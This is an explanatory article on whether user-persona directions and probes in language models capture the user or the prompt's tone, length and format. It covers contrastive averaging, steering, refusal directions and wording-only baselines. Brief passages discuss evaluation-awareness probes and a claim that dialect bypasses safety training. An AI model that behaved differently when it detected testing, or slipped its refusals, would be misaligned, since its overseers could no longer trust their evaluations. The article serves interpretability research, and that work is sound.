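# Do user-persona directions in language models encode the user, or the tone and style of the prompt?

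## How researchers build a direction for the kind of user a model is talking to

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that predict how a text continues. A model's reply depends on the question and on signs of who is asking. A question about a drug dose may get a technical answer if the wording suggests a pharmacist, and a simpler one if it suggests a worried parent. The *user persona* is the model's estimate of what its user is like, such as trustworthy, malicious, expert or lay. This estimate can be wrong because it is based only on the text.

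Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, usually look for a user persona by comparing the numbers a model produces while reading prompts from two kinds of user. They treat the difference as the model's representation of that kind of user. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports such differences as "linear directions" in several open-weight chatbots (models whose internals anyone can download and inspect). But the two kinds of user seldom write alike, so if the trusted users in an experiment are also the polite ones, the difference may measure politeness.

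### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of *layers*, each of which revises every token's list based on the tokens before it, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". A token's list at a given layer is called an *activation*. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) uses Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

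An activation is like a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is like an arrow in that space. Researchers hope that moving along a particular arrow corresponds to having more of a particular property, such as positive sentiment or trust in the user. Braun reviews the evidence for this idea, called the linear representation hypothesis, and judges that it is approximately true of some properties but almost certainly not true of all of them.

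### Averaging and subtracting

The standard recipe has four steps.

1. Write two sets of prompts, for example 200 in the voice of trusted users and 200 in the voice of suspicious ones.
2. Run every prompt through the model and keep one activation from each, always from the same layer.
3. Average the activations within each set, number by number.
4. Subtract the suspicious average from the trusted average.

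The result is a *contrastive direction*. Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two trusted prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), which average to (4, 1). Two suspicious prompts give (1, 0) and (1, 2), which average to (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

Step 2 requires choosing which activations to use, because each layer produces one for every token. *Persona Matters* (2026) lists three common options: the last token of the prompt, the average over the prompt's tokens, or the average over the response's tokens. The paper uses activations from a layer about halfway up the model, where earlier work found steering most effective. The number of prompts also varies. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the main methods, including one that uses a single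 pair of prompts and a successor that averages over many.

Researchers often write the prompts in pairs and average the differences within pairs. As Braun points out, this gives exactly the same direction as subtracting the two overall averages. Pairing therefore helps only to the extent that it leads researchers to write prompts that are alike in other respects.

The direction's meaning depends on whether the two members of each pair are otherwise alike enough. According to *SYNC* (2026), which applies the method to the assistant's persona rather than the user's, averaging the differences "cancels what is common to the pair and leaves the persona direction". *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) uses much the same subtraction to capture a writing style, on the grounds that it removes shared content and keeps "the local stylistic residual". Both descriptions can be right for their own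 data, because the subtraction keeps whatever differs within the pairs and the researcher chooses what to call it.

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns more generally that the two sets often differ in length, syntax, word overlap, answer format and framing as well as in the target concept, so the direction may encode those other differences. Some teams control for some of them. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 sentence pairs for each of its directions for the assistant's personality traits, and the sentences in each pair match in length, topic and syntax. The listed properties do not include politeness or sentiment.

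### Training a probe instead

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. In the most common version, logistic regression, the researcher labels each activation 1 for trusted or 0 for suspicious, and a fitting procedure searches for a weight for each of the activation's 4,096 numbers so that the weighted sum best predicts the label. The weights are themselves a list of 4,096 numbers, so they also define a direction. A *user-persona direction* is a contrastive direction or a set of probe weights meant to represent a user persona.

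The two methods can give different directions. A difference of averages depends only on the centres of the two groups of points, while a probe also takes account of how the points scatter around those centres. Braun illustrates a case in which the groups overlap heavily along the line between their centres, but a classifier separates them well along another line. A probe is therefore better at sorting the groups, but not necessarily at measuring persona, because it can use any cue that predicts the label. If "please" appears in all the trusted prompts and none of the others, a probe can score perfectly by detecting that word.

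Changing the method does not separate related properties either. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) estimates directions for an empathetic and a formal style in three ways on one small Llama model, and the two directions overlapped considerably under all three. Their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two arrays that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, averaged 0.53 for the difference of averages, 0.49 for logistic regression and 0.41 for a third method, which finds the line along which the pair differences vary most.

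### Reading and steering

Researchers use a finished direction in two ways. One is to *read* with it, which means projecting a new prompt's activation onto the direction to measure how far along it the activation lies. Braun uses a scale on which −1 is the average of the negative set, 0 is the midpoint and +1 is the average of the positive set. In the two-number example, a new prompt with activation (3, 5) scores about 0.33, a third of the way from the midpoint to the trusted average. The activation's second number doesn't affect the score because the direction's second number is zero.

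A score like this depends on the prompts used to produce it. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of a maximum of 1 on new prompts built the same way. They scored only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where the task was to predict what the model answered when asked about its user.

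*Steering* means adding the direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model generates text. The researcher replaces an activation *a* with *a* + λ*v*, where *v* is the direction and λ is the strength the researcher chooses. Reading a direction tests only whether it correlates with the user's type, so researchers use steering to test whether it affects the model's behaviour. A direction that predicts the user's type but changes nothing when added may play no part in that behaviour.

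Steering results vary considerably. Holmov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and then asked it multiple-choice questions about its user. Steering with the ordinary difference of averages changed 21% of the answers, compared with 13% for a random direction of the same size. A direction in a compressed space that they had trained for the purpose changed 78%, but it also changed 37% of the answers about attributes other than the target. Even a large effect limited to the target attribute would not establish that the direction represents the user, since adding a politeness direction would presumably change a model's replies too.

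### Why refusals make the question matter

Researchers have applied the same subtraction to the refusals that developers train into chatbots. A *refusal direction* is a contrastive direction that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed eleven of them, for cases ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. Typical cosine similarities between them were only 0.4 to 0.6, so the common description of refusal as a single direction is a simplification. Still, adding any of the eleven raised refusals in much the same way.

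Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) reported in *Who's asking?* that how readily a chatbot answers harmful requests depends on the user persona. Holmov and colleagues found that refusals also changed when they altered the intent the model inferred but kept the request the same.

A model that answers trusted users more readily may be responding to evidence about who they are or to how politely they write. People can disagree about whether it should respond to such evidence and how much it should need. But if it responds to politeness, a nurse typing in a hurry gets less help than a well-spoken fraudster, and an operator who uses the direction to flag dangerous users will flag brusque ones. Tone could plausibly make a model more willing to answer without any persona being involved. Braun cites earlier work in which steering a model toward positive sentiment also lowered its refusal rate.

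A direction for a user's intent can be hard to distinguish from one for the tone of their prompts. Holmov and colleagues built directions for four user attributes, including intent (from adversarial to benign) and interaction style (from hostile to conversational). The four directions pointed almost the same way, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. They conclude that the model organises all four attributes along one axis. They may be right, but more than half of their 58,000 conversations came from a collection of adversarial prompts. If hostility and bad intent tended to occur together in the data, that alone would make the directions align.

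### A courteous teacher and a curt stranger

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a researcher wants two prompts that ask the same thing, one from a trusted user and one from a suspicious user. The researcher writes this for the trusted user: "Good afternoon. I teach chemistry at a secondary school. Could you please explain, in a short paragraph, whether it is safe to mix bleach with ammonia? Thank you very much for your help." The prompt for the suspicious user is: "bleach n ammonia safe to mix, yes or no, hurry up idiot".

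The pair does not isolate trust, even though both messages are on the same topic. The teacher writes warmly, with a greeting, a "please" and thanks, while the stranger is contemptuous and insulting. The teacher also uses full sentences, capitals and standard spelling. The messages differ in length (33 words against 12) and in the answer they request (a paragraph against a single word). The teacher names an occupation, which suggests expertise, so the pair mixes expertise with trust. If the researcher reads the activation at the last word, one activation comes from "help" and the other from "idiot". The stranger's message also asks a sensible safety question, though rudely, and nothing in it points to a bad purpose.

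Most of these differences are *surface features*, properties of how someone writes a prompt. Five of them matter most here.

| Surface feature | What it covers | A contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Courtesy or deference toward the reader | "Could you please check this?" / "Check this." |
| Formality | Distance from casual speech | "I do not understand the result." / "dont get this lol" |
| Sentiment | Positive or negative feeling in the words | "We had a lovely day at the lake." / "We had a miserable day at the lake." |
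| Length | Number of words or tokens | "Define inflation." / the same request in three sentences |
| Answer format | The form of reply that a prompt asks for or already contains | "Explain why." / "Answer (A) Yes or (B) No." |

Formality, politeness and sentiment often occur together, but they are separate features. "Your previous answer was incompetent" is formal and impolite, while "thx so much ur the best" is casual and warm. A polite request can also carry bleak sentiment, as when someone asks for help with a funeral notice. A surface feature is a *confound* when it differs between the two sets of prompts and could explain the result instead of the persona.

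### What the direction could encode

The direction might encode only style. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found something similar in a system that recommends items based on written user profiles. The model's activations grouped the profiles by vocabulary. The groups were well separated, and edits to the text moved a profile smoothly through the activation space, as they might if the activations represented the user. But the groups matched the genres that 1,500 users had actually reviewed no better than chance. For chatbots, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) finds that wording alone predicts user attributes almost as well as published probes do. The probes might therefore be detecting only style, but this result doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of its user.

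The direction may instead encode a persona that the model infers partly from style. People often make this kind of inference, and it is not obviously a mistake, since an insult is some evidence about the person who writes it. If the model does the same, the direction should correlate with politeness, and a researcher who removed every trace of style would also remove some of the evidence the model uses to infer the persona.

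Alternatively, the model may represent persona and style separately, and the direction produced by the subtraction combines them because both differed between the sets. It should then be possible to remove the style component and keep the persona.

Testing a user who says she is a teacher but writes rudely would help to tell these accounts apart. If the direction encodes only style, she scores like any other rude user. On both of the other accounts, she scores somewhere between a rude user and a polite teacher, so her score alone cannot distinguish them, but asking the model how trustworthy she is might. If rudeness lowers both her score and the model's rating of her trustworthiness, the model has inferred a persona from her style. If her score drops but the model's answers about her don't change, the direction contains a separate style component.

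## Why subtracting two averages also captures tone and length

The rude teacher's score depends on how much of the direction comes from persona and how much from style. A simple model, in which persona and style each add to the activation, gives these proportions. Real language models are more complicated, but the simple model shows how a large set of prompts can produce a direction that mostly measures politeness.

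### The formula

Suppose each prompt's activation is a sum:

activation = base + persona × **a** + s₁ × **b₁** + s₂ × **b₂** + … + noise

The base is the part of the activation that all the prompts share. Persona is 1 for a trusted user and 0 for a suspicious one, so **a** is the change in the activation when only the user changes from suspicious to trusted. Each s is the amount of one surface feature, such as politeness, and the matching **b** is the change in the activation per unit of that feature. Noise is random variation between prompts.

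Now average within each set and subtract. The base cancels because both averages contain it. Persona averages 1 in the trusted set and 0 in the suspicious set, so one whole **a** remains. Each surface feature leaves behind the gap between the sets:

direction = **a** + Δ₁ × **b₁** + Δ₂ × **b₂** + … + leftover noise

Here Δ₁ is the average amount of feature 1 in the trusted prompts minus the average amount in the suspicious ones. A feature drops out of the subtraction only if this difference is zero or the model's activations don't represent the feature. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes an early way to remove one such difference. Its training examples were multiple-choice questions, and the researchers randomised whether "A" or "B" marked the target behaviour so that the direction would not simply encode a letter.

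### A direction for trust that is mostly politeness

In the smallest possible case, each activation has two numbers, the base is zero and there is no noise. Persona changes the first number, so **a** = (1, 0), and politeness changes the second, so **b** = (0, 1). The trusted users all write with a politeness of 2 and the suspicious users with a politeness of 0. The trusted prompts have the activation (1, 2) and the suspicious ones have (0, 0). The direction is their difference, (1, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with persona and 0.89 with politeness.

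Testing the direction on similar prompts would not reveal the problem. We score a prompt by multiplying its activation by the direction, number by number, and adding the results. A trusted prompt scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and a suspicious one scores 0, so a threshold at the midpoint, 2.5, sorts all of these prompts correctly. But a curt prompt from a trusted user has the activation (1, 0) and scores 1, so the threshold classifies it as suspicious. A polite prompt from a suspicious user has the activation (0, 2) and scores 4, so it is classified as trusted.

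Narrowing the politeness gap to 0.5 changes the direction to (1, 0.5) and raises its cosine with persona to 0.89, but doesn't fully remove the effect of politeness. If new users still range from 0 to 2 in politeness, the curt trusted user and the polite suspicious user both score 1, so the direction doesn't separate them.

Small differences between the sets in several surface features also add up. Suppose each of the five features contributes as much to the direction as persona does, and all six effects are at right angles to one another. The cosine between the direction and the persona effect is then 1/√6, or about 0.41, even though no single feature outweighs persona.

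In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found the same pattern of errors in a real model, with probes meant to detect whether the model is being tested. Researchers usually train such a probe by contrasting benchmark questions with everyday chat. Devbunova's probe, trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, flagged 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the everyday messages. But when another model rewrote everyday messages in a benchmark format such as multiple choice, the probe flagged 94.5% of them. It flagged none of the test material written as casual conversation.

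That last figure is weaker evidence than the 94.5%, because the casual tests were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, with little to mark them as tests. Retraining on all four combinations of format and purpose cut the false alarms to 7.2% and raised recognition of the casual tests to 100%, although the new probe may partly have learned to recognise the source datasets. Rewriting the everyday messages in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect. The effect of a gap therefore depends on its size multiplied by how strongly the feature affects the activations, and here layout affected them far more than formality did.

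### More prompts do not help

The leftover noise shrinks with more prompts. If noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each number, its standard deviation in the direction is √(2/n) for n prompts per set. This is 0.28 for 25 prompts, 0.10 for 200 and 0.03 for 2,500, while the politeness gap stays at 2. A larger sample therefore gives a more exact estimate of (1, 2), which is the wrong direction.

Averaging over many examples removes wording that varies at random, but it keeps any style that consistently accompanies the target concept. The usual argument for averaging leaves out this second effect. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses many contrasting examples to isolate the part "consistently associated with the target concept", because a single prompt and its completion also carry unrelated wording and meaning. But if the trusted users are always polite, politeness is consistently associated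 with trust too, so the average keeps it.

A direction can thus be stable without capturing the intended concept. Braun measured stability by computing directions from random subsets of the data and comparing each with a direction computed from 500 pairs. For most of the 36 datasets, about 150 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95. This helps in deciding how many prompts to write, but a direction that encoded politeness instead of the user would pass the same test.

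In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately skewed the topics of their examples to measure how much this harmed steering. They built directions for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, first with a natural mix of topics and then with about 90% of the examples from one topic. Each direction was the average activation for one concept minus the average over all the concepts. With the skewed examples, the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic. Their steering score, which covers fluency and relevance as well as the concept, fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 out of 2.

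When the researchers used their knowledge of the topics to subtract the topic part, the score recovered to 0.583. So the skewed directions still contained the concept, and the planted topic had lowered their score. The experiment tested topic rather than tone, but the formula works the same way for any feature that differs between the two averages.

### Steering can succeed for the wrong reason

The mixture is easy to see in image generators. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) gives the example of an age direction built from phrases such as "young woman" and "old man". Adding it to a prompt changes the gender of the person in the picture as well as making them older. The unwanted part of a direction is harder to see in a chatbot's replies, particularly if the researcher measures only one outcome.

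Suppose the model in the two-number example refuses whenever the second number, politeness, falls below 1, whoever the user is. It answers a polite trusted prompt, at (1, 2). Subtracting the direction (1, 2) changes the activation to (0, 0), and the model refuses. The politeness part of the direction causes this refusal, since subtracting (0, 2) alone would also produce it, while the model would still answer if only the persona part, (1, 0), were subtracted. But a researcher who subtracted the whole direction would naturally report that lowering the model's trust in its user made it refuse.

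The standard control, a random direction of the same size, wouldn't reveal the error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to politeness, so adding or subtracting it would barely affect refusals. The comparison rules out that just any disturbance of that size causes refusals, but politeness could still explain them.

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) described a direction that improved a model's accuracy for the wrong reason. They gave a small Llama model pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. The model answered "entailment" every time, so it got every contradiction wrong. They built a direction by subtracting the average activation on the model's failures from the average on its successes. Adding this direction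 only on the contradiction problems raised accuracy on them from zero to 100%.

They then added the direction on problems where "entailment" was the correct answer. Accuracy dropped from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now answered "contradiction" to many of them. The direction had pushed the model toward the label "contradiction" and had not repaired its logic. Both explanations predict the same result on the original problems, so only problems with the opposite correct answer could distinguish them. The corresponding test for a trust direction would use trusted users who are curt and suspicious users who are polite.

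### Length, and which token the activation comes from

Length can enter the formula like any other feature, with its own gap and its own **b**. Devbunova's benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the everyday messages, and Devbunova resampled the messages to match the lengths before training the probe.

Averaging over a prompt's tokens is another way length can affect the persona number, even if the model's activations don't encode length. If the word "teacher" raises the number by 10 at its own token and has no effect elsewhere, it raises the average by 0.5 in a 20-token prompt but by only 0.1 in a 100-token prompt. In a real model, later tokens carry some information from earlier ones, which reduces this dilution but may not remove it. Xenos and colleagues average over all of a prompt's tokens, as do many others.

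Reading only the last token's activation avoids the dilution, but the result then depends heavily on what that token is, which in the bleach example was "help" in one prompt and "idiot" in the other. One remedy is to end every prompt with the same text. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) ended every conversation with the same request for five films and read the activation at the end of that request. Any difference then had to come from earlier in the conversation, which still includes how the user wrote.

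For their age direction, Ekin and Gandelsman used balanced phrases and read only the tokens for "young" and "old", which reduced the unwanted change in gender. This works when a single word names the attribute, but trustworthiness is seldom expressed in one word.

Braun built directions for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a ready-made answer. The directions differed but steered the model about equally well, so we can't tell from steering success which one is closest to the intended property.

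### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that persona and style contribute independently, but they may interact. For example, courtesy from someone who has just described a grudge might read as menace, so the effect of politeness would depend on who is being polite. We can represent this interaction by adding a term persona × politeness × **c** to the formula. Then, even if both sets are equally polite, the direction becomes **a** plus the average politeness times **c**. Two researchers who both match politeness perfectly could therefore get different persona directions if one uses formal letters and the other uses casual messages.

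Yan and colleagues tested how well the effects of hints about a user's race, gender or age add. They compared the change in activation when a conversation contained two hints with the changes from each hint alone. If the changes simply added, the best-fitting weights on the two separate changes would both be 1. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80. The weighted sums scored between 0.58 and 0.70 on average across the models and pairs of attributes, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Addition is a fair first approximation, but it leaves a sizeable remainder. It was less accurate for the models' film recommendations, because two hints together shifted them 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects.

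The weighted sums also worked only within a conversation. Using the single-hint changes from one conversation to reconstruct the change in another gave a score below 0.16. This suggests that **a** is an average over rather different changes and that no single fixed change corresponds to a persona. The algebra still holds for averages, but an individual user may be far from the position the formula gives.

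Style may also affect activations nonlinearly. Suppose half the trusted prompts rate 0 for politeness and half rate 2, while every suspicious prompt rates 1. Both groups then have an average rating of 1. But if the activation depends on the square of the rating, the squares average 2 for the trusted prompts and 1 for the suspicious ones, so the direction still includes politeness. Matching the full distribution of ratings between the groups would prevent this.

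None of these complications makes an uncontrolled subtraction safer. They mean that closing the gaps is necessary, but may not be sufficient.

### Style as evidence about the user

A defender of persona directions can object that style is evidence about the user rather than contamination. The text is a language model's only source of information about the user, so a trust direction that responds to politeness may be working properly.

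The objection fits a Bayesian account of language models, in which text is evidence that raises or lowers the odds of a hidden fact. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled examples in a prompt as evidence and steering as a change to the starting odds. Their model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B on held-out cases. That study examined personas the language model itself adopted, so applying the account to user personas is a natural extrapolation.

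For the rude teacher, we might start with even odds that she is trustworthy. We might also assume that a trustworthy user is nine times as likely as an untrustworthy one to mention teaching chemistry, and a third as likely to include an insult. The odds become 9 to 3, a 75% chance that she is trustworthy, compared with 90% without the insult. Her rudeness lowers the estimate because we assumed that trustworthy users are less likely to include insults.

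In the two-number example, suppose the first number is the model's estimate of trust, and each unit of politeness raises it by 0.25. A politeness gap of 2 then adds 0.5 to the persona part of the direction. If politeness has no other effect on the activation, the direction is (1.5, 0) and points exactly along persona, even though the two sets differ greatly in tone. If politeness also changes the second number, as before, the direction is (1.5, 2), with a cosine of 0.6 to persona. The objection is right that a politeness gap doesn't necessarily make a persona direction inaccurate. Whether it does depends on how much of politeness's effect on the activation comes through the model's estimate of the user, which only an experiment can determine.

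Whether style is a cue or a rival cause matters most for explaining behaviour. Politeness can raise the model's estimate of how trustworthy the user is, which makes it more likely to answer. Style is then a cue, and it is correct to say that the model answers users it rates as trustworthy. Politeness can also make an answer more likely directly, perhaps because polite questions in the training data usually received answers. If only that happens, the explanation based on trust is wrong, because style is a rival cause. Both effects can occur together.

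Evidence for both comes from Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They signalled a user's race in several ways, including names and dialect, and asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice. They also asked each model to infer the user's race from the same prompts. Inferred race predicted the advice in seven of the nine combinations of model and advice type, generally with a larger effect than the race the prompt was meant to signal. This is what we would expect if the cue worked through the model's estimate of its user. But the text's reading level also predicted the advice in all nine combinations, with inferred race held constant.

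One of the models, OLMo-2, never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet its advice shifted more in response to that dialect than the other two models' advice did. The style of the prompt seems to have affected the advice directly, without an inferred persona. This evidence isn't conclusive, because OLMo-2 answered "White" for almost every prompt that didn't state a race, and a model's internal estimate can change without changing its answer.

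Stating an identity and writing in an associated style can also have different effects on refusals. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B the same 2,219 sentence openings to complete under several conditions. The model evaded 630 of them, for instance by asking for the full prompt, when the user said he was Black, and 116 when the instructions were in African American English. Haq and Saldías interpret the lower figure as a sign that dialect bypasses safety training. However, a plain request that gave no identity drew 95 evasions, so the gap comes mainly from the increase when the identity was stated. Under either interpretation, the statement and the dialect are not interchangeable signals of one persona. The study never combined them in one prompt, so its results don't show what happens when the two conflict.

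### What each possibility predicts when style and identity conflict

From the numbers already used, we can calculate a definite prediction for each of the three accounts of what a direction contains. The table uses Braun's scale, where curt, suspicious users average −1 and polite, trusted users average +1 in every case.

| What the direction contains | Curt trusted user | Polite suspicious user | Effect of an innocent explanation for the rudeness |
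|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | −1 | +1 | None |
| A persona inferred partly from style | +0.33 | −0.33 | Curt trusted user's score rises |
| Persona and a separate style component | −0.6 | +0.6 | None from the style component |

The style-only row's prediction is the only one that doesn't depend on the chosen numbers. If a curt user who states a trusted identity scores no higher than a curt user who doesn't, the direction is not picking up stated identity. The signs in the other two rows could change with different numbers. For example, if each unit of politeness raised the trust estimate by 0.75 instead of 0.25, the curt trusted user would score −0.2 even with no separate style component. A negative score for her is therefore compatible with all three possibilities.

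The model's answers about its user can help show whether a direction encodes politeness or the trust a model infers from it, but a model could represent both. A researcher can check by comparing prompts that differ in politeness but lead the model to rate the user as equally trustworthy. If the politer prompts still score higher on the direction, the direction contains style that the model's rating doesn't reflect.

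Another test is to add an innocent explanation for the insult. Suppose the teacher's message mentions that a pupil grabbed the keyboard and typed it. In the Bayesian calculation, the insult is then no evidence about her, and the chance that she is trustworthy returns from 75% to 90%. The score should rise again if it reflects the model's estimate, but stay low if it reflects tone, because the insult is still in the prompt. The explanation must not be apologetic, because that would make the prompt more polite, and a comparison prompt needs an equally long remark about something irrelevant. A rise would be good evidence of inference, but a score that stayed low would be harder to interpret, since a model might infer trust from tone too crudely to take the explanation into account.

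All of these tests rely on the assumption that a stated identity and a writing style affect the same internal estimate. Holmov and colleagues found poor transfer from explicit cues to natural conversations, which is a reason to doubt this. If "I am a teacher" changes one part of the activation and a teacher's phrasing changes another, a direction could fail to respond to the statement and still track something real about the user.

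## How well the wording alone predicts the user's attributes

A probe that identifies users correctly may be using only information that a word count would capture. Researchers can check this by training a second classifier on the text alone, without a language model, and comparing the probe's accuracy with the second classifier's, which is the *wording-only floor*. A probe that only matches the floor may still be detecting a real user persona, but its accuracy isn't evidence of one.

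### The probes behind the user-model claim

In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard reported that a chatbot, Llama-2-Chat-13B, builds an internal model of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Real conversations where the user's attributes are known are scarce, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute, which produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute.

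The Harvard group trained two kinds of linear probe on the model's activations. The *reading* probes use the activation after an added prompt that asks the model about the user, and they scored 0.94 to 0.98. The *control* probes, which the group used for steering, use the activation at the end of the user's message, just before the model replies. They scored 0.91 to 0.96. Always guessing the most common category would score 0.25 for age, 0.50 for gender and 0.33 for the other two attributes.

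### What a classifier can do without the language model

In October 2026, Pranjal Garg, an independent researcher, measured in *How High Is 0.6?* how much of this accuracy a classifier can reach using only the text. Garg represented each of the same conversations by its *n-grams*, here single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and runs of two to four characters. N-grams that were frequent in the conversation and rare in the collection got more weight. Garg then trained several ordinary classifiers on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. A linear classifier, the same type as the probes, did best for every attribute.

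| Attribute | Wording-only floor (95% interval) | Floor from the user's turns only | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's 95% interval, so the test doesn't show a clear difference between the probes and the n-grams. Every control probe scores below the floor, and the ones for age and education score below the interval. The n-grams therefore predicted the attributes at least as well as the activations the Harvard group used for steering. Garg's floors apply only to these four attributes, so probes for trust or expertise need their own floors.

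### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg also proposes a way to put such comparisons on one scale. For a numerical target, such as a city's latitude, the floor is the share of the target's variance that the best prediction from some restricted information would explain:

floor = 1 − (average variance left once the restricted information is known) / (total variance)

The *ceiling* is the same quantity for the full input, and the *headroom* is the ceiling minus the floor. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

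share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance. The best achievable accuracy for these conversations is unknown, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1. The floor for gender is 0.92, which leaves headroom of 0.08. The reading probe scores 0.02 above the floor, so it recovers about a quarter of the headroom (0.27 using unrounded figures). The control probe scores 0.01 below the floor, so its share is negative.

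The one-quarter figure is very unstable. The reading probe recovers 45% of the headroom if the true floor is 0.89, the bottom of its interval, but none if the floor is 0.94. The figure also depends on the ceiling. If some of the role-played users gave no sign of their gender and the highest achievable score were 0.95, the same probe would recover two thirds of the headroom. On a test set of 580 to 900 conversations, the difference between probe and floor is only 12 to 18 conversations. Garg therefore relies on the raw scores for the user attributes and considers the normalised ones too sensitive to interpret.

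### Where the cues come from

The floor hardly changed when Garg removed the assistant's replies and trained on the user's turns only. The cues were therefore in what the role-played users wrote, even though a chatbot often adapts to its user and its replies could have revealed the attribute.

Some of those cues may be specific to the model that wrote the conversations. Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. The released data contain no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education. Garg concludes that the classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 plays each kind of user, which is one reason to write prompts with several text generators.

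The effect of changing the generator is smaller than it looks, because Llama-2-Chat's conversations were harder to classify to begin with. A classifier trained and tested only on those conversations scored 0.93 for age, 0.77 for gender and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. Changing the generator lowered these scores by 5 points for age, 1 for gender and 7 for socioeconomic status, so almost all of the total drop for gender came from the harder conversations. The two 95% intervals overlap for age and gender but not for socioeconomic status.

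The probes have no comparable score, because the Harvard group trained them on both generators' conversations together. If a gender probe trained on GPT-3.5's conversations still scored 0.94 on Llama-2-Chat's, where the word count scored only 0.76, the model's activations would clearly be adding information that the word count doesn't capture.

### Why a probe at the floor may still read a user model

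Garg notes that the role-players wrote their conversations to reveal the attribute, so a word count was bound to predict it well whether or not the model also represents its user. The accuracies therefore can neither establish nor rule out a user model. Garg adds that a proper test would need conversations in which the wording doesn't give the attribute away.

A language model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the user than the text does. The n-grams also retain most of the text. The floor therefore measures how much a simple classifier can learn from n-grams in a few thousand labelled conversations. To beat it, a probe needs cues in the text that the language model can interpret from its training and the simple classifier can't.

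Garg compared the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 with a classifier that used only n-grams. On statements that compare two numbers, the n-gram classifier predicted which were true with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99. But when Garg trained it on these statements and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translation, it scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. The published probes, trained and tested on the same statements, scored 0.97. Nothing in the wording of the number statements helps with Spanish vocabulary, so the probes must have been picking up something else.

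Bouchaud and Ramaciotti Morales (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on prompts in which users explicitly stated their demographics, then applied them to prompts with only a name or an occupation. In four open models, the probes' readings for names agreed with census data on gender and race, and their readings for occupations correlated with workforce statistics. A word-count classifier trained on explicit statements could not link a first name to a gender, so wording alone does not explain these results well. But the probes may be detecting the model's associations with a word rather than its representation of the user. For example, "nurse" could produce a female reading even if the user is only asking how to thank a nurse.

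The probe and the word count may also be right about different conversations. Out of 100 conversations, the word count for gender gets about 8 wrong and the reading probe about 6. Combining them gains very little if those 6 are all among the 8, but a combined classifier could in principle get all 100 right if the two sets of errors don't overlap. *Conditional probing*, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, tests this by training one classifier on the baseline information and another on the baseline and the activations together, then measuring how much accuracy the activations add.

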